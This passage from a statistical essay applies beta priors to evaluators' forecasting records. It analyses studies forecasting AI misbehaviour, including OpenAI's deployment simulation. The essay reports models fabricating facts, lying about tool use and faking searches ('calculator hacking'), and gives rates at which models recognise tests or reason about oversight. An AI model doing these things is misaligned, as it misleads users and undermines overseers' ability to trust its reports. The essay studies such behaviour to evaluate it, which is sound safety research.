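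The choice of prior makes little difference for the invented record. The probability of a hit on the next forecast is 0.794 with the uniform prior, 0.797 with Jeffreys's and 0.800 with Haldane's. If we use only the results for the system on which the evaluator scored 4 out of 10, the probabilities are 0.417, 0.409 and 0.400 respectively.

None of these priors uses what people usually know about forecasters. The uniform prior gives even odds that an evaluator making yes/no forecasts is right less than half the time, in which case a reader would do better by reversing every forecast. If other evaluators have long records on similar questions, their accuracies provide a more realistic starting point. Suppose these average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A beta distribution with mean p₀ and variance v has concentration

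κ = p₀(1 − p₀)/v − 1

which here is 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20. Splitting 20 in the ratio 7 to 3 gives Beta(14, 6). After 80 hits in 100, the reader with this prior would give the next forecast a probability of 94/120, or 0.783.

The standard deviation v in this prior should describe how much the evaluators' accuracies differ, but raw hit rates also vary by chance. With only ten forecasts each, evaluators who all had an accuracy of 0.7 would have hit rates with a standard deviation of about 0.145. Using that as v would make the prior far too weak. The prior is also reliable only if the new evaluator resembles the others and their records were published regardless of how good they were.

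How far such doubts matter depends on the length of the record. If two readers have priors with the same concentration but different means p₀ and p₀′, then after the same n forecasts the hit-rate terms in their posterior means are identical and cancel. What remains is

difference in posterior means = κ/(κ + n) × (p₀ − p₀′)

With κ = 20, readers who start from 0.7 and 0.9 still differ by 0.13 after ten forecasts, but by only 0.03 after a hundred. A weaker prior reduces the disagreement faster, but it also makes the estimate vary more when the record is short. The formula doesn't determine which κ best balances the two.

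### A test of prior strength

One way to find out is to try different priors on real data, which a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, made possible. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* requires a program to predict whether an AI system will answer each question of an unfamiliar benchmark correctly, without running the system. Here the program is the evaluator, and θ is the system's rate of correct answers on the benchmark. The mathematics is the same as for an evaluator's hits.

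For each pair of system and benchmark, the organisers split the questions at random into two halves. The program gives probabilities for the results in one half after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 results from the other. Each of these six sets of predictions gets a Brier score, for which lower is better. The final score is a weighted average of the six, with weights of 0.1 for the first and last and 0.2 for each of the others.

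Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, describe an entry that consists of little more than the beta update. They took each system's prior mean, p₀, from its results on public benchmarks, or used a global average of about 0.507 if it had too few results. They set the concentration to 2, so after s correct answers in n the program predicts (2p₀ + s)/(2 + n). It does not use the text of the questions. In the team's one run on the organisers' private data, it scored 0.188, about a quarter below the 0.25 from always predicting 50 per cent.

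The more informative experiment used public data. The team replayed results from 79 pairings of systems and benchmarks, with eight random splits of each, and changed only the prior. When fitting a prior mean they left out the family of benchmarks that they were about to predict. Keeping the fitted means and varying the concentration gave these scores:

| Concentration | Weighted average score | Score after 31 results |
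|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| 8 | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| 32 | 0.229 | 0.192 |

A concentration of κ = 32 did worst, because even after 31 results the prior still had about half the weight. Very weak priors also lost some accuracy, because a single result moves the prediction too far. With κ = 0.5, one correct answer moves it from 0.5 to 0.83.

The fitted means did not help. With the concentration kept at 2, replacing them all with 0.5 gave a score of 0.1996, against 0.2003 with the fitted means. A beta prior with mean 0.5 and concentration 2 is the uniform prior, so Laplace's rule of succession did as well as a prior built from almost 17.7 million public responses. With no results to go on, predictions from the fitted means scored 0.253, slightly worse than saying 50 per cent every time. Means that were far off did make early predictions worse,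 and the overall score was 0.242 with a prior mean of 0.1 and 0.232 with one of 0.9. By 31 results, all these priors scored between 0.174 and 0.175.

This is weaker evidence against informed priors than it may appear. For 46 of the 79 pairings, Ergun and colleagues had no system-specific mean and used the global average instead. That average was close to 0.5, so the two priors were nearly identical in more than half of the comparisons. The team also acknowledges that it had repeatedly inspected and tuned its method on the same public panel, so the success of κ = 2 there is partly a result of selection. The run on private data used only that prior and was not repeated, so there is no estimate of how much luck affected its self-reported score. The model ignores differences in difficulty between questions, and nobody checked whether its intervals contain the true rate as often as they should.

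The concentration that works best for benchmark results may not suit evaluators. A concentration of 2 works well when the true rates are spread over most of the range from 0 to 1, as they may be for AI systems on assorted benchmarks. The accuracies of competent evaluators on similar questions probably lie closer together, which would justify a larger concentration. The experiment still supports using a weak prior when the reader has little idea how much the accuracies vary, because a bad guess at the mean soon loses its influence as data accumulate.

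### Perfect records

The choice of prior matters much more when there are no misses. Suppose an evaluator has been right 20 times out of 20. Under a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(21, 1), with density 21θ²⁰, and the next forecast is a hit with probability 21/22, or about 0.955. The raw hit rate of 1 would imply that the evaluator cannot be wrong, which 20 forecasts are far too few to establish.

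What is the chance that the next 20 forecasts are all hits as well? It is tempting to raise 21/22 to the twentieth power, which gives 0.39. The correct answer is 21/41, or 0.51. The second of the new forecasts matters to the run only if the first was a hit, and by then the evaluator has 21 hits out of 21 and a probability of 22/23 for the next. The third has probability 23/24, and so on:

21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 × … × 40/41 = 21/41

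Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Raising 21/22 to a power treats the evaluator's accuracy as known to be 21/22, in which case the reader would learn nothing from another 19 hits.

The gap also follows from uncertainty about θ. A run of k hits has probability E[θᵏ], the posterior average of θᵏ, which is larger than the kth power of the average θ whenever θ is uncertain and k is at least 2. Very accurate evaluators produce most of the long runs, so the possibility that θ is 0.99 raises the average more than the possibility that it is 0.92 lowers it. For k = 2 the gap equals the posterior variance. Here the chance of two more hits is 21/23, or 0.9130, and (21/22)² is 0.9112. The difference of 0.0019 is the variance of Beta(21, 1).

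The posterior mean is therefore enough for predicting the outcome of one forecast but not the joint outcome of several, as Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*. They give the example of four components that each fail with an average probability of 0.1. If that probability is known exactly, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. If it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19 for all of them, the average is the same, but a joint failure is more than six times as likely. They also work out the range of joint probabilities that a given mean allows. For a posterior mean of 21/22, the probability of 20 more hits could be anything from 0.39, when θ is known exactly, to 0.955, when the evaluator is either always right or always wrong and the reader doesn't know which.

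Forecasts of rare disasters raise the same problem, and the error can be large. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises extending an expert's probability of nuclear war in the next year to a century as if it were the known bias of a coin. At 5 per cent a year, a figure chosen to make the effect visible, the coin calculation gives a 0.6 per cent chance of avoiding war for 100 years. In a model that starts at 5 per cent but lowers its estimate after each peaceful year, the chance is 17 per cent. With more realistic inputs, the probability of war within the century is 76 per cent by the coin calculation and 57 per cent with updating.

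A beta prior reproduces most of this, and the calculation can be done by hand. Beta(1, 19) has a mean annual probability of war of 5 per cent and gives a century without war a probability of 19/119, or 16 per cent. An expert with this prior who says 5 per cent today would say 1/60, or 1.7 per cent, after 40 peaceful years.

One commenter on the post objects that an exchangeable model is unsuitable over long periods because the underlying risk changes. The same objection applies to evaluators. The figure of 21/41 assumes that the next 20 forecasts are of the same kind as the first 20, so it is too high if the systems are becoming harder to predict.

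It also depends heavily on the prior. The table compares the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors with the one based on other forecasters' records.

| Prior | Next is a hit, after 80 of 100 | Next is a hit, after 20 of 20 | Next 20 all hits, after 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.794 | 0.955 | 0.51 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.71 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0.800 | 1 | 1 |
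| Other forecasters, Beta(14, 6) | 0.783 | 0.850 | 0.07 |

Haldane's prior is useless here because, without a single miss, the posterior has infinite area. Its entries of 1 are the limits as α and β approach zero. The other three priors are defensible, and their answers in the last column range from 0.07 to 0.71. They differ so much because the chance of a long run depends on how much probability lies very close to θ = 1, and 20 hits provide little information about that. Someone who needs a long run without mistakes should therefore report the answer under several priors.

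### How many hits establish high accuracy?

After n hits and no misses, the posterior under a uniform prior is Beta(n + 1, 1), and the probability that θ exceeds some value x is 1 − xⁿ⁺¹. With 20 hits, the reader can be 89 per cent sure that the accuracy exceeds 0.9, but only 19 per cent sure that it exceeds 0.99. For 95 per cent credence in more than 0.99, the condition is

0.99ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n + 1 ≥ 298.07, so the evaluator needs 298 forecasts without a miss. Showing an accuracy above 0.9 with the same credence takes 28, and showing one above 0.999 takes 2,994. Each additional nine in the accuracy threshold multiplies the number of forecasts required by about ten. Jeffreys's prior reduces the 298 to about 190, because it places more probability on accuracies near 1.

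A single miss anywhere in the record raises the number of forecasts the evaluator needs from 298 to 472. A miss can also leave the reader less certain about θ than before. The standard deviation of the posterior is 0.043 after 20 straight hits, but rises to 0.058 if the next forecast is a miss, because the miss makes accuracies around 0.85 plausible again. Ergun and colleagues show that, in their model, another observation always reduces the variance when averaged over the possible results, multiplying it by (κ + n)/(κ + n + 1).

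These numbers assume that the judge never makes a mistake. Bosse and colleagues estimated that their automated judges were wrong about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, even a forecaster that was always right would have almost no chance of being recorded as correct 298 times in a row. Supporting a claim of 99 per cent accuracy requires a considerably more reliable judge.

### The worst prior consistent with a few beliefs

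Engineers who assess safety-critical software often face perfect records. The shutdown system of a nuclear power station may have passed thousands of tests without failing, and the assessor has to say how likely it is to work the next time. A complete prior is hard to justify, and the answer may depend on details of the prior that nobody has evidence for. Researchers on software reliability, among them Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and Zhao, therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic answer these priors give.

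The stated beliefs can be simple. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives two examples for a robot in a dangerous situation: 80 per cent confidence that it will have no catastrophic failure there, or 90 per cent confidence that the probability of such a failure is below 0.001. Neither determines how the rest of the probability is distributed.

The method can be applied to the evaluator with 20 hits out of 20. Suppose the reader states just one belief, a 10 per cent probability that the evaluator is never wrong about forecasts of this kind, and wants the chance of 20 more hits. The other 90 per cent could go anywhere below θ = 1. Placing it at a low accuracy would do little harm, because the perfect record would then all but rule it out. Placing it very close to 1 would also do little harm, because the future forecasts would then nearly all be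 hits. The worst choice is in between, at an accuracy that could easily have produced the record and could easily fail to repeat it. If all 90 per cent sits at accuracy t, the chance of 20 more hits is

(0.1 + 0.9t⁴⁰) / (0.1 + 0.9t²⁰)

which is smallest at t ≈ 0.93, where it equals 0.48. So a reader who accepts the 10 per cent and nothing else can claim at least a 48 per cent chance of another perfect run, slightly less than the 51 per cent from the uniform prior. With a belief of 50 per cent in infallibility the guarantee would be 83 per cent. The word "conservative" therefore has to be understood relative to what the assessor has put in. A belief that a piece of software contains no faults can rest on a mathematical proof about its code, and it's hard to think of comparable grounds for believing that a forecaster never errs.

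A single miss removes this guarantee. It rules out infallibility, leaving only the unrestricted 90 per cent. If all of that is on one accuracy, no record can shift it, however improbable the record would be at that accuracy. Since that accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero, the guaranteed chance of further hits is zero, even after a thousand hits and one miss. To avoid this, the reader has to state further beliefs that limit how much probability can go to low accuracies.

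Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of such stated beliefs and any number of failures. They also calculate how many more occasions without failure a conservative assessment requires. Under a uniform prior, software that has worked on 4,602 occasions in a row has a probability of about 0.99 of working on all of the next 46. They then kept only three facts about the uniform prior: the probabilities it gives to a failure rate below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that agrees with these, the same claim requires 46,861 occasions without failure.

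The uniform prior puts most of its probability on high failure rates, which a few hundred successes are enough to rule out. The worst prior puts nearly all of its probability on a failure rate of about one in 4,200, which is low enough to remain plausible after a long test. The ratio between the numbers of occasions the two priors require is smaller once the record contains failures. With nine failures, the uniform prior requires 46,239 occasions in total and the worst prior requires 245,460, a little over five times as many.

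This method seems too cautious. Nobody believes that the failure rate must be one of three exact values, and a guarantee of zero after a thousand successes and one failure looks absurd. Salako and Muhammad agree that the worst prior does not represent what the assessor believes. They reply that the guarantee is very low because the stated beliefs and the record support so little, and that the remedy is to find evidence for more detailed beliefs. As the beliefs become more detailed, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer. This is a convincing defence of using the method to check safety claims, but the guarantee is still not a good estimate. Someone who used it as the probability of a hit in every decision would reject many evaluators who deserve trust.

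After a failure, one can repair the fault, discard the old record and restart the test, or keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Littlewood and Wright, whose 1997 work Salako and Muhammad extend, found the second option more conservative. Similarly, if an evaluator revises its method after a miss and asks readers to count only the forecasts made since, they have to trust that the revision improved the method.

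The method uses a conservative prior, but its estimates can still be overconfident if other parts of the model are wrong. It normally assumes that results are independent for a given failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to tests that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad report from work of this kind that small departures from independence can change conclusions substantially.

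Missing detail in the record can do similar damage. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that decides whether to intervene. In their example, it makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two failures to intervene in danger. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't separate the two kinds, and they find that it can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively. A total of 80 hits has the same weakness, because no choice of prior can recover the separate accuracies on refusals and on compliance.

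## The records of evaluators who forecast AI behaviour

When people test AI systems, they can use a beta prior for the rate at which a system shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request, or for the evaluator's accuracy, θ. The trials are the system's responses in the first case and the evaluator's forecasts in the second. The two are easy to confuse because both calculations start from a count out of n and end with a beta posterior. The entry in the AIMS competition estimated a rate of behaviour.

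### A precise rate and a poor record

Suppose an evaluator tests how often ten systems agree with users' false claims, using 1,000 conversations for each. One system agrees in 300 of them. Under a uniform prior, the posterior for its rate is Beta(301, 701), with a 95 per cent interval from 0.27 to 0.33, and the estimates for the other nine are about as precise. The evaluator then forecasts whether each system's next version will agree more or less often, and gets four of the ten right. The posterior for the evaluator's accuracy on such forecasts is Beta(5, 7), with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

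The 10,000 conversations are evidence about the current versions, but the forecasts are about the next ones. Another 10,000 would make the ten rates more precise without changing the posterior for θ, which is based on ten trials.

Knowing the precise rate of a behaviour may not help much in forecasting single conversations, even with the same version. If a system agrees half the time and nobody can predict when, a forecaster who knows the exact rate will still be wrong about half the time. If a behaviour occurs less than once in a thousand conversations, a forecast that it won't happen is nearly always correct, even if the estimated rate is off by a factor of ten.

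A study can therefore have a very large sample and still contain little evidence about θ. The best-documented record of forecasts about AI behaviour draws on about 1.3 million conversations, but its most quoted result is 12 hits out of 13.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Developers usually test a model before release on prompts that people wrote or selected because they are likely to cause trouble. The share of bad responses to such prompts is a poor guide to the share in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an alternative that they tried on OpenAI's own models. It has five steps:

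1. The team draws a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model, which is not yet public, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
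5. After the release, the same graders count the same misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

The study tracked 20 categories. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work on a task in the background. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded only the last reply in each conversation. The conversations involved four models, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The sample included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

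Williams and colleagues made only their GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes. They report that they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and did not look at the outcomes until the next day. They made the forecasts for earlier models after the fact.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first, Challenging Prompts, uses an existing set of OpenAI tests made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model does worse on them than the old one, the forecast is that misbehaviour will increase. This method covers nine of the 20 categories. The second method assumes that every rate will stay the same as the previous model's.

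Over three releases, the real rates in the nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of changes this large.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published in June, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories. Of those 20 categories, 11 had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer in 8 of these.

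#### The unsupported first hypothesis

The results did not support the first registered hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast more accurately than the previous rates did. The registered test scored each forecast by how probable it had made the observed count. The simulation scored slightly worse on average across the 20 categories (p = 0.66).

That average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies; the previous rate was 268 and the actual rate was 322. For lying about tools, it forecast 198; the previous rate was 65 and the actual rate was 207. The simulation was therefore less accurate than the previous rate in the first category and more accurate in the second, and these differences nearly cancel in the average.

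Because two categories carry so much weight, small mistakes can change the result. The registered analysis used 74 instead of 267.7 as the previous rate for fabricated facts. The simulation was ahead on average (p = 0.20) until this error was corrected, which put it behind.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would also forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts. It did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the team found and fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't count this result as confirmation.

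#### A 21-fold miss

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of 3.2.

Chance variation in the outcome can't explain the gap. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in 700,000 conversations is about 250 cases, enough to place the true rate between roughly 31 and 40 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. To check this, they had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations and compared the new replies with the originals. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have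 been a factor of about 2.5.

Tools are especially hard to simulate, because a web page or a folder of files may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate experiment on 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees, a second language model imitated the tools' responses. Another model then judged which of two sessions was real and which was simulated. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one as real about 50 per cent of the time. It did so 11.6 per cent of the time at first, and 49.5 per cent once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and a database of past tool responses.

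#### New and rare misbehaviour

A list of 20 forecasts can be accurate and still omit the behaviour that matters most. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would appear in GPT-5.4 more often than about 3 times in 100,000 conversations, and the audit of real conversations found none. This result supports the hypothesis only if the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The main evidence that it does is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. Under a uniform prior, one success in one trial gives a probability of 2/3 that the audit would catch the next such behaviour. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so the audit may be less likely to catch rarer behaviours.

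The method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, it has a less than 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for rarer failures.

#### Do the models recognise the simulation?

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use, in which case its test results are not exchangeable with its later behaviour. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of test recognition in GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to classify conversations as real or as tests, and searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for any reasoning about oversight.

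| Share of conversations | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The simulation is much closer to real use than the traditional tests are, and the first two columns draw on hundreds of thousands of conversations, so chance is not a serious concern. However, these are rates of behaviour, so they add no correct forecasts to the record. They also come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference.

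### Twelve hits in thirteen

With a uniform prior, 12 hits in 13 give a Beta(13, 2) posterior for the simulation's accuracy, with a mean of 0.87 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.66 to 0.98. For Challenging Prompts, 7 hits in 13 give a mean of 0.53 and an interval from about 0.29 to 0.77. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the results as 92 and 54 per cent without mentioning the sample of only 13 cases.

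These intervals are wide, but they still assume that the 13 cases are exchangeable with each other and with the forecasts that someone will rely on next. Readers can check this assumption using the detailed results that Williams and colleagues published.

#### Selection by outcome

Nobody could have identified the 13 cases in advance, because the factor of 1.5 refers to the change after the release. Someone deciding whether to release a model has a forecast for every category but doesn't know which rates will change that much. Across all 27 combinations of category and release, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. On the 14 smaller changes, where a coin flip would be right 7 times on average, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

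It makes sense to set small changes aside, because their direction may be noise, as it probably is for self-harm content, which went from 5.6 to 5.5 cases per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But one can select changes by their predicted size, which is available before release, instead of their observed size. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 combinations, and the simulation was right about the direction in 10 of those 12. The table compares these ways of counting, all with uniform priors.

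| Cases counted | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right | Simulation's accuracy, mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change of at least 1.5× | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0.87 (0.66–0.98) |
| Simulated change of at least 1.5× | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0.79 (0.55–0.95) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 0.72 (0.55–0.87) |
| All changes, GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 0.73 (0.44–0.93) |

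The second and third rows are a better guide for someone who has to act on a forecast. The two methods tie in the last row, which includes only forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes. Of the 13 cases in the first row, only four come from GPT-5.4. The simulation was right on all four, and Challenging Prompts was right on two.

Selecting categories by outcome distorts the comparison with the previous rate even more. Using the previous rate as a forecast assumes no change, so its error equals the change that occurs. Selecting categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 therefore selects those where this forecast was off by at least that factor. The simulation was closer in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. Its full record of 11 out of 20 gives a probability of about 0.67 that it would be closer in more than half of similar categories, compared with 0.93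 from the selected 11.

#### Recurring categories

The 13 cases come from only seven categories. Hate and extremism each appear three times, once for every release, and both rose, fell and rose again. Successive cases also share data. GPT-5.1's rate of hateful content was 38 per 100,000, compared with 11 for the model before it and 18 for the one after. That high rate produces both a large rise and a large fall, so a simulation that estimates it accurately will probably score two hits.

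Rates that had jumped tended to jump back, so the simple rule of predicting that every category would move in the opposite direction to its last change would have done well. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, this rule gets 7 of the 8 large changes right, the same as the simulation, and 11 of all 18 changes, compared with the simulation's 13. The comparison is unfair to the simulation because the rule comes from looking at the results. But it shows that 12 of 13 is less impressive than the same score on 13 unrelated questions, where coin flips would almost never do so well.

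One language model also labelled the simulated and real replies in all the cases, so a hit means that the simulation predicted this grader's labels. If the grader misses some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after the release, and the forecast will look accurate.

#### The same cases for both methods

Both methods were tested on the same 13 cases, so the comparison depends on the cases where only one of them was right. The simulation was right in all five of these cases. A uniform prior on the share of such cases that the simulation gets right gives a Beta(6, 1) posterior, and a probability of 0.98 that the simulation is more accurate.

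However, three of the five cases are about extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts in the Challenging Prompts tests, so that method had no basis for predicting a rise or a fall. The paper counts these ties as misses. Excluding them leaves only two cases and lowers the probability to 0.88. Excluding ties makes a bigger difference over all 27 changes. When ties count as misses, the simulation alone was right six times and Challenging Prompts alone was right twice, which gives a probability of 0.91. Without the ties, the counts are three and two, and the probability is 0.66.

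Counting ties as misses is defensible, since a method that can't predict anything about extremism has a real weakness. But that weakness is a gap in coverage, and there are only five cases for judging which method to trust when their predictions differ. The simulation's stronger advantage is that it forecasts actual rates in all 20 categories, whereas the Challenging Prompts tests need a further statistical model to turn their scores into rates.

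Outside researchers can't repeat the study with OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time. The forecast rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data.

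### Forecasting from the training data

Deployment simulation requires a finished model. A forecast would be more useful before training, when a developer can still change the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasts can be made that early. Each forecasting question specifies a model, a set of examples for further training, and a kind of misbehaviour such as flattery or deception. The forecaster gives the probability that training on those examples will make the misbehaviour clearly more common. To find the answer, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, before and after training it on the examples.

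The benchmark has over 5,000 such questions about 17 models. The test set has 426 cases involving the five most capable models and training data that the forecasters had not seen. Misbehaviour increased in about 22 per cent of these cases, so a forecaster who always said "no" would be right about 332 times. To remove this advantage, the researchers resampled the test set so that half the answers were "yes".

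On the balanced set, leading language models did no better than guessing when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent. A more elaborate system reached 69.7 per cent. It uses a language model to read the training data and rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A small statistical model then combines these ratings with the base rate for that kind of misbehaviour and the way the model being trained behaved beforehand. On the original cases, the system's Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for a forecast of 22 per cent every time.

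The system's balanced accuracy of 69.7 per cent is the average of its accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases. Many pairs of accuracies have that average, so it doesn't determine how many of the 426 original cases the system got right. If the system were right on 60 per cent of the "yes" cases and 79.4 per cent of the "no" cases, it would be right on about 320 cases overall. With the two accuracies swapped, it would be right on about 274. Both totals are below the 332 that always saying "no" would get right, although the system is clearly more informative.

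Even an exact count would overstate the evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of training data mattered more than the model or the kind of misbehaviour, so cases that share training data will tend to have the same answer. All 426 cases also involve just five models, which is a small sample for estimating how well the system forecasts the behaviour of a sixth.

### Forecasting from a single response

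Some forecasts concern one system's behaviour on one question. For example, a user may want to know whether a reasoning model would give the same answer if asked again. Running it ten more times would settle this, but would take a lot of compute because the model writes out a long chain of working before each answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained other models to make this prediction from one response.

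Their "behaviour forecasters" start as copies of the model they predict. One version estimates how often a rerun would give the same answer. Another estimates how much removing each part of the question would reduce the chance of that answer. The researchers produced the training data by running the original model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version. The main model they predicted was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, answering questions about mathematics, factual claims and logic.

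They judged the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put all the cases in the right order and around 0 if the order is random. The trained forecasters did better than two much larger models that read the same responses:

| Forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing part of the question | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Same answer on a rerun | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |

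These correlations can't be converted into a number of hits, because the forecasts are of proportions and a rank correlation ignores their size. A forecaster whose estimates were all 0.3 too high could have a perfect rank correlation and still be wrong, for many answers, about whether the answer would recur at least half the time. To count hits, the researchers would have to choose a threshold like this and apply it to each forecast.

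The number of independent trials would also be much smaller than the number of forecasts. The test of removed parts has 16,320 forecasts, but they come from 281 questions. More than 70 per cent of the forecasts belong to 81 logic questions, each of which has well over a hundred removable parts. Forecasts about the same question depend on the same response, so treating them as 16,320 independent trials would make the posterior far too narrow.

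A count would be evidence of accuracy on questions like those used in training. Levy and colleagues also trained forecasters on two of the three sets of questions and tested them on the third. For reruns on the logic questions, the correlation was 0.005, no better than ordering them at random. It rose to 0.438 after further training on logic questions. So a good record on one kind of question can't be assumed to carry over to another, even when the forecaster is predicting the same system.

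### Forecasting machine-learning experiments

The number of correct predictions can almost be worked out for a study of a different kind of forecast. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models how a proposed change to a machine-learning program would affect its score. The programs solved eight small tasks from past competitions, such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed 288 changes and carried them out. Five models then predicted each new score from the program, its original score and the change.

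The researchers excluded 19 changes because a run had failed or a model had given no usable prediction, which left 269. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly for 82 per cent of them, and Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, for 69 per cent. Given rounding, Opus 5.5 was correct on 220 or 221 changes and Kimi K3 on 185 or 186. With 221 correct predictions and a uniform prior, the posterior for Opus 5.5's accuracy has a mean of 0.82 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.77 to 0.86.

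The researchers had asked the models proposing changes to aim half of them at improving the score and half at worsening it. Claude Fable 5.1's attempts to improve the score worked 88 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62 per cent and Kimi K3's 52 per cent. Of the changes meant to worsen the score, 15, 15 and 27 per cent respectively improved it. If no change left the score unchanged, a forecaster who knew the intention behind each change but understood nothing about the programs would have been right about 74 per cent of the time. The forecasting models were not told the intentions, but the comparison suggests that 69 per cent is a modest achievement and that 82 per cent reflects some insight.

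The interval for Opus 5.5 is probably too narrow, because the 288 changes cover only eight tasks and form 24 families of 12, in which later changes build on earlier ones. Accuracy also differs greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions of the size of the change explained 94 per cent of the variance on one task and 39 per cent on another, while GPT-6 Astra's explained between 2 and 81 per cent. A forecast about a ninth task is therefore much less certain than one would expect from 269 trials.

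Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some small changes in score may be due to luck. Every model's accuracy rises when they leave out modifications that had little effect, but this selects cases by their outcome, as with OpenAI's 13 cases. The correct predictions are evidence that a language model can predict how a modification will affect a small program's score, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can predict deception or refusal in another language model.

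### How well do people predict a language model?

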